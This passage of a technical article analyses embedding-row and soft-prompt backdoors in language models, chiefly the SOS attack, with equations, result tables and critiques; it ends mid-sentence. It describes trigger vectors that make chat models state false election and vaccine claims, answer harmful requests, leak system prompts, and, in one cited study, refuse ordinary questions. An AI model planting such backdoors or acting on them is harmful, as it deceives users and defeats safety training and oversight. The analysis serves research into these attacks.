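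An intact row doesn't guarantee a working backdoor. Fine-tuning changes the layers that process the row, and if they change enough, the same vector might no longer have the same effect. In the 2021 experiments, the effect lasted through three epochs of fine-tuning on a sentiment task, in a model that was already a sentiment classifier.

### Models that use one table for input and output

The argument that the clean term is zero assumes that the model uses the embedding table only to read. Many models also use it to write. They have no separate output matrix, and instead score each possible next token with that token's own embedding, an arrangement called weight tying. Luo, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *onóna*, write the two uses of the table $E$ as

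$$e_j = E_{x_j}, \qquad z_t = E h_t,$$

where $h_t$ is the final vector at position $t$ and $z_t$ holds the scores of all the tokens. The trigger's score is therefore $E_r \cdot h_t$. When an attacker replaces $E_r$, that score changes at every position in every text, even if the trigger never appears.

The softmax function then passes the change on to every other token. Suppose the original model gave the trigger a probability of $p_r$, and the new row raises its score by $\Delta$. The probability of any other token $v$ becomes

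$$p'_v = \frac{p_v}{1 - p_r + p_r e^{\Delta}}$$

For a rare trigger with $p_r$ of one in a million, a rise of 5 lowers the other probabilities by about 0.015%, which nobody would notice. A rise of 15 gives the trigger a probability of about 77%, and the model would start writing it in the middle of ordinary answers. Training doesn't control $\Delta$, because the attacker's loss covers only triggered inputs. SOS doesn't limit the length of its vectors either, and longer vectors can produce more extreme scores. An attacker who wanted to keep normal behaviour intact would therefore need clean text to measure it on.

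Weight tying is most common in small models, where the table takes up a large share of the parameters. Lopardo, Harish and colleagues calculate in *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (2026) that separate input and output tables hold 73.4% of the parameters in a 70-million-parameter model, compared with 9.2% in a 2.8-billion-parameter one. *Ministral 3* (2026), which describes Mistral's small open models, gives the same reason for sharing the table only in the 3-billion-parameter version.

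| Model family | One shared table | Separate tables |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 0.6B, 1.7B and 4B | 8B and larger |
| Ministral 3 | 3B | 8B and 14B |
| Gemma 3 | all sizes | none |
| OLMo 2 and 3 | none | all sizes |

The Qwen3 row combines information from Lopardo and colleagues and the developers' *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025). The Gemma 3 row comes from NVIDIA's *Model Quirks*, a page of software documentation. The sources conflict on Llama 3. NVIDIA reports that only versions under 2 billion parameters share a table, but PyTorch's *llama3_2_3b*, a function that builds the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, shares it by default. Very large models tend to use separate tables, and *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) gives DeepSeek-V3-Base as an example. Liu and colleagues surveyed 291 downloadable models and found that 101 shared a table.

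The SOS experiments don't show how much damage the attack does to a model with a shared table. They used Llama 2, Mistral and two Vicuna models built on Llama. According to *What are tied Embeddings* (2025), the standard versions of Llama and Mistral keep separate tables. BERT shares its table, but a BERT classifier outputs scores for a few classes, not for the vocabulary, so the 2021 results don't show this either.

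Sharing one table between input and output also weakens the explanation for why the backdoor survives fine-tuning. The softmax gives every token some probability, so a shared row gets a gradient from the output side at every step, even when its token is absent. Liu and colleagues found near-zero rows for usable tokens in 67 of the 190 models with separate tables, but in none of the 101 with shared ones. Fine-tuning a text generator with a shared table would therefore keep changing a poisoned row, though a rare token's gradient is usually small.

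### Triggers that turn up in ordinary text

Even with separate tables, the clean term is zero only for texts without the trigger. If a fraction $q$ of ordinary texts contains it, the average change across all of them is

$$\mathbb{E}[\mathcal{L}_{\text{clean}}] = q \cdot \mathbb{E}[\mathcal{L}_{\text{clean}} \mid \tau \in x].$$

If a token makes up one in a million tokens of normal writing, a 500-token document has about a 1 in 2,000 chance of setting off the backdoor by accident. When this happens, the model also misses the word's ordinary meaning. Yang, Backes and colleagues recommend rare tokens to attackers who don't want the backdoor to activate often, and common tokens to those who do. An attacker who picks a common token can no longer guarantee that the model will behave normally.

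How rare a token is depends on who uses the model. The default SOS trigger, "é" with a space before it, is unusual in English but common in Portuguese, where it means "is". A poisoned model would probably misbehave on almost any paragraph of Portuguese. The identical scores came from an English benchmark, which could not reveal this.

A new trigger token doesn't overwrite an existing embedding. But if the attacker also gives it a row in the output matrix, the softmax assigns it some probability, which slightly lowers the probabilities of the other tokens.

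### The data an attacker still needs

An attack that needs no clean data still needs some data. SOS needs its attack pairs, and the 2021 attack needs thousands of passages, although any long text will do. "Data-free" in the 2021 study means that the attack uses no data from the victim's task.

Some SOS attacks start from clean data. Yang, Backes and colleagues made the pirate-style pairs from ordinary questions and answers, but they used this data to teach the new style, not to protect the model's usual behaviour.

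## Why can a single vector redirect a frozen model?

A frozen model applies the same calculations to an adversarial embedding as to any other input vector. One vector can still change a whole answer through attention, the step in each transformer layer where one position takes in information from others.

### How the vector reaches the answer

At each layer, the model multiplies the vector at every position by three fixed matrices to get a query, a key and a value. Position $i$ compares its query $q_i$ with the key $k_j$ of each position $j$ that it can read. The closer the match, the larger the share of attention $A_{ij}$ that position $j$ receives. The output $t_i$ is an average of the values, weighted by those shares:

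$$A_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d_k})}{\sum_r \exp(q_i \cdot k_r / \sqrt{d_k})}, \qquad t_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\, v_j$$

Here $d_k$ is the length of a key. An attacker who chooses an input vector therefore chooses its key and value at the first layer, within what the fixed matrices allow. The key affects how much attention other positions give the vector, and the value is what they receive from it.

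In SOS training, the vector comes after the user's text. Each position attends only to itself and earlier positions, so the vector can change the answer but not how the model encodes the user's text. The model computes the first answer token at the vector's position, where the vector also supplies the query and so affects how much weight each part of the text gets. Every later answer token can attend to the vector's keys and values at every layer, and to the answer so far, which the vector has already influenced.

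The vector's position also matters in the deeper layers. A vector at the start of the input has no earlier tokens to attend to, so its keys and values are the same for every input. A vector placed after a question attends to that question in the first layer, so its keys and values from the second layer onward vary with the question, even though the stored vector stays the same.

### Why training finds more than a search over words

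If the model always picks the most probable next token, a one-token written prompt determines everything that follows, so a vocabulary of $V$ tokens gives at most $V$ different outputs. There are $V^N$ possible outputs of $N$ tokens. Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023) proved in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?* that there is a transformer that can produce any of them from a single trained vector.

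Their proof stores the output in the vector's coordinates. To produce token numbers $Y_1, \dots, Y_N$, the vector is

$$s = \left( \frac{Y_1 - 1}{V}, \dots, \frac{Y_N - 1}{V} \right)$$

Petrov and colleagues designed a model's weights by hand so that it reads the coordinates of an input vector one at a time. With a vocabulary of four tokens, the vector (0.5, 0, 0.75) makes the model write the third token, then the first, then the fourth. Changing the vector can produce any of the 64 possible three-token outputs, whereas changing a single real token could produce at most 4. No ordinary training would produce these weights, but the researchers also tested a real model, LLaMA-7B. Prompting it with each of its 32,000 tokens in turn led to 24,426 different completions. By adjusting the first input vector instead, they found 46,812 different ten-token outputs without searching exhaustively.

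Continuous search is also easier because each gradient step can improve all the vector's numbers at once. When the search is limited to real tokens, a small step from one token's embedding usually ends at a point that belongs to no token, so methods such as GCG have to test replacing whole tokens.

### How much text fits in one vector

In *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) measured how much text a single vector can make a frozen model reproduce. They put a separate trainable vector in front of each text and trained it, with the usual next-token loss, to make the model reproduce that text. The texts were books from Project Gutenberg, fan fiction published after October 2024 (too late for the models to have trained on it) and sequences of random dictionary words. The table gives the longest texts, in tokens, that a single vector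 could recover.

| Model | Books | Fan fiction | Random words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 80 | 80 | 65 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 160 | 192 | 139 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 512 | 512 | 316 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1,024 | 1,024 | 460 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1,568 | 1,568 | 792 |

Books and fan fiction gave nearly the same results, so the models were not just reciting memorised books. Size helps, but it is not the only factor. Pythia-2.8B reproduced only 128 tokens, fewer than the much smaller Llama-3.2-1B.

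"Recovered" here means that the model predicted more than 99% of the tokens correctly when given the correct text before each one. A 1,568-token text could therefore contain about 15 errors, and when a model continues from its own output instead, one wrong token can lead to more. Kuratov and colleagues call the compression lossless, which slightly overstates the result for the longest texts.

How much text a vector can recover depends on how unpredictable the text is, and only indirectly on its length. Each model had its own threshold for total cross-entropy, the sum of the model's next-token losses over the whole text. A vector could fully recover a text below that threshold. For harder texts, it reduced the cross-entropy by a roughly constant amount. In Llama-3.1-8B this reduction was 4,866 bits for books, 4,769 for fan fiction and 4,541 for random words, even though the recoverable random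 sequences were only half as long. Random text reaches the threshold at a shorter length because the model can't predict any of the words from context.

These figures are well below what the numbers in a vector could theoretically hold. For a vector of $d$ numbers at $b$ bits each, the maximum number of tokens $L$ is

$$L \le \frac{d \times b}{\log_2 V}$$

One input vector for Llama-3.2-1B has 2,048 16-bit numbers, so it can encode at most about 1,931 tokens from the model's vocabulary of 128,256. On books, the vector raised the number of correctly predicted tokens by 426, or 22% of that maximum. The amount of text stored grows almost in proportion to the number of vectors, and with 16 vectors the same model recovered 7,168 tokens.

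A fixed false sentence takes perhaps 10 to 30 tokens, which is within the capacity of even the smallest model in the table. The comparison isn't exact, because an SOS vector also has to override the question before it, while the vectors Kuratov and colleagues trained did not. But SOS does produce fixed sentences in practice, and storage capacity is a simple explanation for why one vector is enough.

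### Can a vector teach a model something new?

Reproducing one text is a different problem from responding correctly to inputs that the vector never met in training. Petrov and colleagues found a limit on the second ability. Suppose a trained vector $s$ stands in front of the input and position $i$ gives it a share $a_i$ of its attention. The layer's output at that position becomes

$$t_i' = a_i\, v_s + (1 - a_i)\, t_i$$

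where $t_i$ is the output without the vector. The prefix takes attention from every other token in the same proportion and adds a push in the fixed direction $v_s$. If a position divides its attention 60:30:10 among three words and the prefix takes half, the words are left with 30, 15 and 5. The ratio between them is unchanged, and no choice of $s$ can alter it. Fine-tuning can, because it changes the matrices that produce the queries and keys.

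Petrov and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to sort ten digits into ascending order, which it did with 91% accuracy. After full fine-tuning, it could sort them into descending order with 85% accuracy, but training a prefix instead gave 0%. The original model attended to the smallest digits first, while descending order requires attending to the largest first.

The prefixes did much better when the model already had the skill. Another model had learned four tasks (sorting upwards, sorting downwards, adding one to each digit and adding two) with nothing in the input to indicate which one to do, so it got each right about a quarter of the time. A prefix trained for one task raised accuracy on it to between 90% and 98%. In a 40-layer model trained on the same tasks, ten prefix vectors reached 93% on a new combination of them, sorting upwards and then adding one. They reached 1% on counting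 how often each digit occurred, which required a skill outside the four tasks.

LoRA, which trains small additions to the weight matrices, learned to count with 92% accuracy in a four-layer model. A prefix with the same number of trainable values scored 0%, so the small number of values doesn't explain the prefix's failure.

But the formula covers only one attention layer whose other inputs stay the same. The push from the first layer changes the inputs to the second, where a prefix can change the relative attention among the words. Petrov and colleagues showed that, for two attention layers with nothing in between, the second layer's score for a pair of positions becomes a scaled-down version of its old value plus three terms: a constant, one that depends only on the reading position, and one that depends only on the position being read. Fine-tuning can also change how the two positions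 match each other, which this prefix can't do directly. In a model with dozens of layers, such effects build up in ways that the one-layer result doesn't describe.

Petrov and colleagues (2024) softened their claim accordingly. In the first version of their paper, from October 2023, they wrote that soft prompts are "strictly less expressive" than full fine-tuning and can't learn tasks that need new attention patterns. In the version published at the ICLR conference, they wrote that soft prompts are "potentially less expressive" and "may not be able to" learn such tasks.

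Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, arrive at limits by another route. They treat a pretrained model as a Bayesian predictor, one that weighs up which of the tasks in its training data it is facing. In the simplest case its prediction is

$$p(y \mid \text{prompt}) = \sum_{\text{task}} p(\text{task} \mid \text{prompt})\; p(y \mid \text{task}, \text{prompt})$$

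A prompt shifts probability from some tasks to others, but it can't raise the probability of a task that started at zero. Genewein and colleagues conclude that only changing the weights can overcome some of the limits on prompting. This account may describe trained vectors less well than written prompts, since a trained vector can be unlike any input in the training data.

### Proofs that a prefix can do anything

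Other theorems appear to contradict these limits. Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2024), in *Prompting a Pretrained Transformer Can Be a Universal Approximator*, proved that a single attention head with suitable fixed weights can approximate any continuous function on a hypersphere, the set of vectors of length 1, if it gets the right prefix. Each of the $N$ prefix vectors stores a location $c_k$ and the output $u_k$ that the function should give there. For an input $x$, the head computes

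$$f(x) \approx \frac{\sum_{k=1}^{N} e^{\lambda\, x \cdot c_k}\, u_k}{\sum_{k=1}^{N} e^{\lambda\, x \cdot c_k}}$$

An input close to $c_k$ gives most of its attention to the corresponding prefix vector and receives roughly $u_k$. The constant $\lambda$ sets how sharply attention falls off with distance. The prefix acts like a look-up table with smoothing between the entries.

Petrov's doctoral thesis, *Universal In-context Approximation* (2025), explains why both results can be true. The look-up table works through how the user's words attend to the prefix, which the earlier result doesn't restrict. It doesn't need to change how those words attend to each other.

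The proof is of little use to an attacker with one vector, because with $N = 1$ the fraction reduces to $u_1$ and the head gives the same output for every input. More vectors allow more varied behaviour, but the prefix length that the proof guarantees is enough grows as $\epsilon^{-(10 + 14m + 4m^2)}$ for an error of $\epsilon$ on a hypersphere of dimension $m$. At $m = 8$, the smallest dimension that the theorem covers, halving the error multiplies this length by $2^{378}$. The bound may be far from tight, so much shorter prefixes might work.

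The 2023 paper describes a model in which a single vector does control the response to each input. The vector can encode any rule that maps one input token to one output token, but it needs a coordinate for every token in the vocabulary, and the model's weights are again designed by hand. Petrov leaves open whether ordinary training produces models with these universal properties, and his proofs for transformers omit the normalisation steps that limit the effect of vectors with very large magnitude.

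In *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers*, Hsu and Lai (2026) prove that a one-layer attention network with random rather than hand-designed weights can approximate any function in a broad class of smooth ones, given a suitable soft prompt. They construct each prompt by solving a system of equations, and greater accuracy requires longer prompts, longer vectors or a wider network. A suitable prompt may still be long or hard for training to find. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a short prefix trained on a GPT-2 model with random weights did barely better than always guessing the most common label.

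### Counting vectors to measure distance

If soft prompts mostly draw out existing abilities, the number of vectors needed might indicate how close a model is to a behaviour. *Soft Prompts for Evaluation* (2025) measures this closeness by training soft prompts of increasing length until extra vectors stop helping, a point it calls conditional saturation. A behaviour that needs one vector is "natural" to the model, one that needs many is distant, and one that no number of vectors can produce may be impossible to elicit through the input.

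In one test, soft prompts were trained to make the chat version of TinyLlama predict general web text again, undoing some of its chat training. The loss fell from 2.334 to 2.296 with 16 vectors and to 2.294 with 64, so 16 vectors were enough for nearly all the gain. By this measure, chat training had made only a shallow change to the model.

The number of vectors needed to produce a behaviour is an imperfect measure of how natural that behaviour is to the model. Llama-3.1-8B can reproduce 792 tokens of random words from one vector, although such a sequence isn't natural to it. For fixed text, a count of one may only mean that the text fits in one vector. The count is more informative when the behaviour has to carry over to new inputs. A high count can also reflect poor training, such as the badly chosen learning rate that spoiled the SOS jailbreak on Vicuna-7B. Llama 2 needed more vectors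 than Vicuna-7B for a comparable jailbreak success rate, which fits the idea that its refusals were harder to undo, but Yang and colleagues didn't set out to measure how much harder.

### Which attacks need an existing skill

The pirate-style attack needed only a single training pair on Vicuna-7B, which is probably too little to teach a model a new style. More likely, the vector selected a style the model had already learned from its training data. This is an inference from the result, and repeating the attack on a model trained without any pirate speech would test it directly.

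The same explanation fits jailbreaks, since the harmful content comes from the model and not from the training pairs. In the first version of their paper, Petrov and colleagues concluded from successful adversarial prompts that safety training masks unwanted skills without removing them. Their argument relied on the strong claim that prompts can't create new behaviour, which they later softened. Masking is still the more likely explanation for SOS, given how little the training pairs contain. Prompt stealing also fits, since it only requires copying text from the input, which language models can already do.

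A vector can store a passage that the model has never seen, including facts it didn't know, but it probably can't teach the model a new skill, which has to work on inputs outside the vector's training pairs. Petrov and colleagues predict that examples in a prompt won't teach a model to translate into a language absent from its training. Their experiments suggest that an attacker who wants to add a new skill would do better to train the weights.

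No theorem rules it out for SOS, however. Petrov and colleagues note that their results may not cover soft prompts placed after the input, because the prompt's keys and values in deeper layers then depend on the input. They leave open whether this position is more powerful. Li and Liang found that vectors trained between the input and the output did worse than vectors trained in front of the input, but they trained the vectors at every layer, so the deeper keys and values did not depend on the input. If a user types the trigger at the start of a message, its vector acts as a prefix to the rest, and the one-layer limit applies to how the rest of the message attends to itself.

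## What have these attacks made language models do?

Yang and colleagues used SOS to make chat models repeat a fixed sentence, talk like pirates, include a false claim in their answers, comply with harmful requests and reveal their system prompts. They tested Vicuna-7B, Vicuna-13B, Llama-2-7B-Chat and Mistral-7B-Instruct, all from 2023. The Vicuna models are Meta's original Llama fine-tuned on user-shared chatbot conversations. Nobody appears to have published a replication on a model from 2025 or 2026, so the figures below all come from one research group and one generation of small models.

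The table gives the main results with one vector trained on ten examples. The first row shows each model's lowest average ROUGE-L score in six tests. ROUGE-L measures how closely two texts match, from 0 to 1. The other rows show the number of successes out of 100.

| Goal | Vicuna-7B | Vicuna-13B | Llama 2 | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed sentence (lowest ROUGE-L) | 0.998 | 0.961 | 0.971 | 0.978 |
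| Pirate style, on instructions | 98 | 99 | 98 | 84 |
| Pirate style, on questions | 97 | 95 | 99 | 93 |
| Harmful requests answered, SOS | 96 | 95 | 60 | 82 |
| Harmful requests answered, GCG | 51 | 48 | 21 | 30 |
| System prompt copied exactly | 100 | 96 | 98 | 98 |

### Fixed sentences, pirates and false claims

For the fixed-sentence attack, Yang and colleagues chose three targets: the false claim that Donald Trump won the 2020 US presidential election, the false claim that coronavirus vaccines caused monkeypox, and a threat to kill the speaker's boss. They tested each on 1,000 instructions from Alpaca and 1,000 questions from a second collection, RQA. In its usual form, ROUGE-L is

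$$\text{ROUGE-L} = \frac{2L}{m + n}$$

where $m$ and $n$ are the numbers of words in the output and the target, and $L$ is the largest number of words that appear in both in the same order. If a model gets one word wrong in a nine-word sentence, $L$ is 8 and the score is 16/18, or about 0.89.

Average scores ranged from 0.961 to 1.000. The lowest exact-match result was for Vicuna-13B on RQA questions, where it gave the monkeypox sentence exactly for 907 of 1,000 inputs. On the same questions, it produced each of the other two sentences 994 times. Mistral's lowest exact-match score, 967, was also for the monkeypox sentence. The paper doesn't explain the difference or report how much scores vary across repeated training runs, so part of the difference could come from the random numbers that each vector starts with. This is still the best-supported result for SOS, because the test sets are large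 and judging success only requires comparing two strings.

Pirate speech is harder to score. Yang and colleagues gave an older OpenAI model four scored examples and had it rate how pirate-like each answer was, from 0 to 10. They counted a rating of 7 or more as a success, after checking which cut-off best separated ordinary answers from pirate ones. Average ratings ranged from 8.25 to 9.16.

The rating measures only the accent, although the attack is also supposed to preserve the answer's meaning. In one published example, a user asks Vicuna-7B why water comes out of car tailpipes, and the pirate answer mentions engine coolant. The usual cause is water vapour from the burning fuel. Vicuna-7B might have made the same mistake without the trigger, but the experiment didn't compare this answer with one given without it.

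There is much less evidence on subtle misinformation. Yang and colleagues trained a vector on ten of 120 questions that GPT-3.5 had written about Trump and the 2020 election. They checked the answers to the remaining questions by hand but reported no success rate, only that some answers worked better than others. In the published example, Vicuna-7B gives the correct date of the election, falsely states that Trump won it, and then discusses turnout among young people. The attack can therefore put a false claim in an otherwise plausible answer. All the questions were about Trump or the election, so the results don't show what the trigger would do to a question on another subject.

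### Harmful requests

The jailbreak test used 100 requests from Harmful Behaviors, a public set of 500 from the research behind GCG. An attack counted as successful if the model didn't refuse and gave a reasonable answer, and Yang and colleagues checked a random subset of the successes by hand. Llama 2 answered none of the requests without the vector, 60 with it, and 88 with five vectors.

They suggest that Llama 2 and Mistral resisted more than the Vicuna models because their developers had trained them better for safety. This is plausible, but the models also differ in other ways. The figures are also somewhat imprecise because the sample was only 100 requests. The result of 60 is consistent with a true rate from about 50% to 70%.

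These rates measure how often the attacks stopped a model from refusing, not how useful its answers would be to an attacker. Two of the published answers list numbered steps for a crime, and one step in each is to commit the crime. A model that has begun its answer by agreeing can write circular instructions like these even if it knows little about the subject.

SOS beat GCG by between 39 and 52 requests on every model, far more than chance would explain. GCG had the advantage of training on 25 requests for 1,000 epochs, while SOS trained on ten requests for ten epochs. But Yang and colleagues ran out of graphics memory and had to set GCG's batch size to 128. The batch size determines how many candidate token replacements GCG tries at each step, so GCG might have found better strings with a larger one.

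The comparison supports the claim that freely adjustable embedding values are easier to optimise than real tokens. However, an attacker who can only send messages to somebody else's chatbot could use GCG but not SOS, because SOS requires altering the model file.

### System prompts

To test prompt stealing, Yang and colleagues used 100 Alpaca instructions as system prompts and sent the trigger as the user's message. The models copied 96 to 100 of the prompts exactly. These prompts were short and came from the same collection as the training examples, so they were easier to steal than a company's real instructions.

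They also tried a public collection of 153 prompts that people had written for ChatGPT, which are longer and more complicated. On these, Vicuna-7B's average ROUGE-L was 0.683, and it was 0.816 when they trained the vector on 100 Alpaca instructions instead of ten. If the copy and the original have the same length, a score of 0.683 means about two-thirds of the words match in order. The paper doesn't report how many of these prompts were copied exactly, so the average could also come from a mix of perfect copies and complete failures. It also gives no results on these prompts for the other three models.

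One pair of results for the short prompts can't both be right as described. Vicuna-7B copied 100 out of 100 exactly, yet its average ROUGE-L was 0.959. An exact copy has a ROUGE-L of 1 and no output can score below 0, so

$$\text{average ROUGE-L} \ge \text{share of exact matches}$$

The results for two other models also break this rule. Vicuna-13B has 96 exact matches and an average of 0.950, and Llama 2 has 98 and 0.950. One of the fixed-sentence tests breaks it too. In that test, Vicuna-13B produced the exact threat 994 times in 1,000 but averaged 0.985.

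Yang and colleagues may have counted an output as exact if it contained the prompt along with extra text, or their two measures may have treated punctuation and unusual characters differently. Vicuna-7B scored 0.995 on a third measure, BLEU, which compares short runs of words, so the copies were probably very close to the originals. The inconsistency therefore casts little doubt on the finding that SOS can steal short prompts, but it does mean that differences of a few hundredths between models may not be meaningful.

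### How little training is enough

Yang and colleagues varied the training settings on Vicuna-7B. Training on five examples was enough for a perfect ROUGE-L score on the fixed sentence, and training on one gave 91 pirate answers out of 100. The jailbreak's success rate dipped with very few examples, then rose to 96% with ten.

The attack also needs fewer than the ten epochs used. After one epoch, or about ten updates, 86 of 100 answers were already in pirate style. The jailbreak's loss stopped falling after about four epochs. Of the four learning rates tested, from 0.001 to 0.5, 0.1 worked best overall. At 0.5 the jailbreak collapsed, but the fixed sentence and the pirate style still worked. Vicuna-7B was one of the easiest models to attack, so these settings are probably close to the minimum an attack needs.

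Another test trained vectors on one kind of input and evaluated them on another. The fixed sentence carried over almost perfectly, with a ROUGE-L of 1.000 from Alpaca instructions to RQA questions and 0.994 in the other direction. Pirate style carried over less well, probably because only the pirate answers depend on what the user asked. A vector trained on questions succeeded on 79 of 100 instructions, compared with 98 for one trained on instructions. From instructions to questions, the drop was smaller, from 97 to 92, and could be due to chance.

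### Moving a vector to another model

Vicuna-7B, Llama 2 and the original Llama-7B all use embeddings of 4,096 numbers, so a vector trained on one fits into the embedding table of another. Yang and colleagues tried several combinations, including a vector trained on two models at once.

| Vector trained on | Vector placed in | Fixed sentence, exact (of 1,000) | Fixed sentence, ROUGE-L | Pirate style (of 100) | Harmful requests answered (of 100) |
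|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | Llama | 1 | 0.889 | 6 | 96 |
| Vicuna-7B | Llama 2 | 0 | 0.014 | 7 | 1 |
| Llama 2 | Llama | 0 | 0.053 | 1 | 10 |
| Llama 2 | Vicuna-7B | 0 | 0.048 | 7 | 4 |
| Both | Llama | 1 | 0.421 | 0 | 98 |
| Both | Vicuna-7B | 995 | 0.998 | 19 | 95 |
| Both | Llama 2 | 6 | 0.028 | 8 | 11 |

The jailbreak vector from Vicuna-7B worked on 96 of 100 requests in Llama, the model Vicuna-7B was fine-tuned from, but on only one in Llama 2. Yang and colleagues suggest that the vector defeats both Vicuna-7B and Llama because Vicuna-7B kept Llama's safeguards through fine-tuning. But the original Llama is a base model, trained to continue text and not to refuse requests, so it may have had few refusals to suppress. Still, the vector from Llama 2 succeeded on only ten requests in Llama, so Llama didn't give usable answers with every vector. Yang and colleagues don't report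 how Llama responded to the 100 requests with no vector, which would show how much the Vicuna vector contributed.

Fixed sentences hardly transferred, with at most one exact match in 1,000 when a vector was moved to a model it hadn't been trained on. Llama came close with the election sentence, scoring 0.889. The sentence has nine words, so a model that got one word wrong every time would receive that score. The same vector had almost no effect in Llama 2, and pirate style didn't transfer to any model.

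Training one vector on Vicuna-7B and Llama 2 together did not help much. The shared vector still worked on Vicuna-7B for fixed sentences and harmful requests, but it made Llama 2 produce the fixed sentence only six times in 1,000. It was also worse at making Vicuna-7B write in pirate style, where the score fell from 98 to 19. These results suggest that an attacker needs a separate vector for each model, unless the models are closely related. Training each vector takes only about 100 updates.

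### A token that protects text

Yang and colleagues tested their copyright token, which is meant to make a model ignore the text it surrounds, by writing 20 questions, each with two passages that support different answers. For example, a question about what powers a vehicle came with one passage about a lithium-ion battery and another about solar panels. They chose questions that the models probably couldn't answer from their training. They used ten questions for training and ten for testing. They protected each passage in turn, so each model had 20 tests.

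| Model | Gave the answer from the unprotected passage (of 20) | Gave the answer from the protected passage (of 20) |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 15 | 0 |
| Vicuna-13B | 16 | 1 |
| Llama 2 | 20 | 5 |
| Mistral | 20 | 0 |

Mistral gave the permitted answer in every test and never used protected text. Llama 2 always gave the permitted answer but added the protected one in a quarter of the tests. Vicuna-7B never used protected text but failed to give the permitted answer five times. A website owner would care most about the right-hand column, but 20 tests are too few to be reassuring, because zero failures in 20 are consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 17%. The tests also come in pairs that share a question, so they are less informative than 20 independent tests would be.

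The method works only on models whose developers have installed the token, and it applies to text that a model reads while answering, not to text used to train it. But the same token works for any content, so any number of people could mark their pages with it.

Yang and colleagues also propose model fingerprinting, though they did not test it. A publisher would train a model to give a fixed reply to a secret trigger, then try the trigger on somebody else's model to check whether it is a copy. The fixed-sentence results suggest that planting the fingerprint would be easy. To be useful, the fingerprint would also have to survive any changes the copier makes to the model, including fine-tuning it or restoring the trigger token's original embedding row.

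### Normal use, fine-tuning and quantisation

Yang and colleagues ran clean and poisoned models on GLUE, a set of English language-understanding tasks, to check that the attack did no damage when the trigger was absent. The scores were identical for the three models in the published table, which omits the fourth, Mistral. This omission is not serious, because Mistral keeps separate input and output embedding tables.

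The result is convincing because the scores match exactly, as the theory predicts. The benchmark alone would be weak evidence. The three models scored between 0.497 and 0.578 on QNLI, where guessing gets about half the answers right, so they had little ability on that task to lose.

A bigger weakness is that nobody tested whether the SOS trigger still works after a poisoned model is fine-tuned or quantised. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) lists persistence among the main measures of an attack, alongside its success rate and the model's clean performance. Persistence is how well the attack keeps working after further fine-tuning on clean data, against defences or on a different task. The SOS experiments cover a change of dataset and one defence, ONION, which removes suspicious words from the input. The 2021 attack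 did survive fine-tuning, but it was tested on BERT classifiers, not on models that write text.

Quantisation matters because one attacker Yang and colleagues describe publishes a compressed copy of a popular model. Park and colleagues provide some indirect evidence. They trained the embedding of a new word to shorten the answers of an 8-bit version of Mistral-7B-Instruct, and the word cut the average answer from 303 words to 53, so a single embedding can control a quantised model. But they trained and tested at the same precision, so this doesn't show whether a vector trained on the full model would still work after the other parameters are rounded.

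### Evidence from newer models

The closest experiments on newer models had harmless aims. Hewitt and colleagues trained words for refusals, flattery and short answers in Gemma-3-4B-IT, a 2025 model. On 100 test questions, the word for refusals closed 95% of the gap between the model's usual answers and the training examples. The words for flattery and short answers closed slightly more than 100%, going beyond the examples. One embedding can make a newer model refuse ordinary questions, the opposite of a jailbreak. This took far more training examples than SOS needs, and the experiments didn't test whether an embedding could make the model stop refusing, copy a system prompt or state a chosen falsehood.

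Park and colleagues found that a trained word isn't always better than plain English. The word they trained to produce short answers closed 95.5% of the gap on 300 test prompts, compared with 94.8% for a written instruction. For answers suited to children, the trained word closed 69.2% and the written instruction 85.7%. If anyone can request a style in words, an attacker would use an embedding for it only to hide the request inside an innocent-looking token.

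Malicious work on embeddings has also continued, with EmbedX and the 2025 attack on reasoning models, but neither repeats the SOS experiments. EmbedX makes rare words, misspellings and translations share a single trained vector, so any of them sets off the backdoor. According to the survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), EmbedX was more efficient and persistent than earlier attacks in experiments on four models and six languages. This suggests that embedding backdoors can work in languages other than English, for which SOS has no results.

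The largest recent models given a trained token in these studies are Qwen3.6-27B, Gemma-4-31B and OLMo-3.1-32B. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* describes training a token on each frozen model to stand for a bad trait, such as giving reckless advice about extreme sports. On the frozen Qwen model, the token raised the log-probability of reckless answers relative to safe ones by only 0.6 to 1.6 nats, a roughly two- to fivefold increase in the odds. An ordinary English instruction raised it by 4 to 14 nats, which increased the odds at least fiftyfold. Typed prompts could also push the internal state of all three frozen models at least as far in the token's direction as the token itself did.

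This result doesn't show that large new models resist SOS, because only one of the six kinds of training question asked for a reckless answer. The rest taught the model to recognise and name the trait. The training also penalised vectors longer than a typical embedding, a limit that SOS doesn't have.

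## How do backdoors work in soft prompts shared as separate files?

The maker of a poisoned soft prompt wants it to do its ordinary task well, such as sorting reviews into positive and negative, so that people keep using it. The maker also wants it to produce a chosen wrong answer when the text contains a trigger. Experiments since 2022, mostly on text classification, have reported attack success rates above 90% and often close to 100%. It is less clear how many people load soft prompts made by strangers.

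### A prompt that is present in every input

The attacker trains the soft prompt $P$ on clean data $D_c$ and triggered examples $D_p$ together, while the model $f$ stays frozen:

$$\min_{P} \left[ \sum_{(x,y) \in D_c} \mathcal{L}\big(f([P;x]),\, y\big) + \sum_{(x^*,y_t) \in D_p} \mathcal{L}\big(f([P;x^*]),\, y_t\big) \right]$$

This is the general backdoor objective with $P$ in place of the model's parameters. An embedding-row attacker can drop the clean sum, because the model uses the altered row only when the trigger appears. But the model uses $P$ with every input, so any change to $P$ can change its outputs on ordinary text.

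The triggered examples all have the same target, such as "positive". If the attacker trained on them alone, the easiest solution would be a prompt that makes the model answer "positive" to everything. The clean examples penalise that solution and also train the prompt for its task.

The trigger keeps its normal embedding in this attack, so the backdoor has to come from the way the model combines the trigger with the prompt. A purely additive model, like the one in the earlier worked example, couldn't do this. If the ordinary words contribute $s$ to the score, the prompt $v$ and the trigger $c$, then

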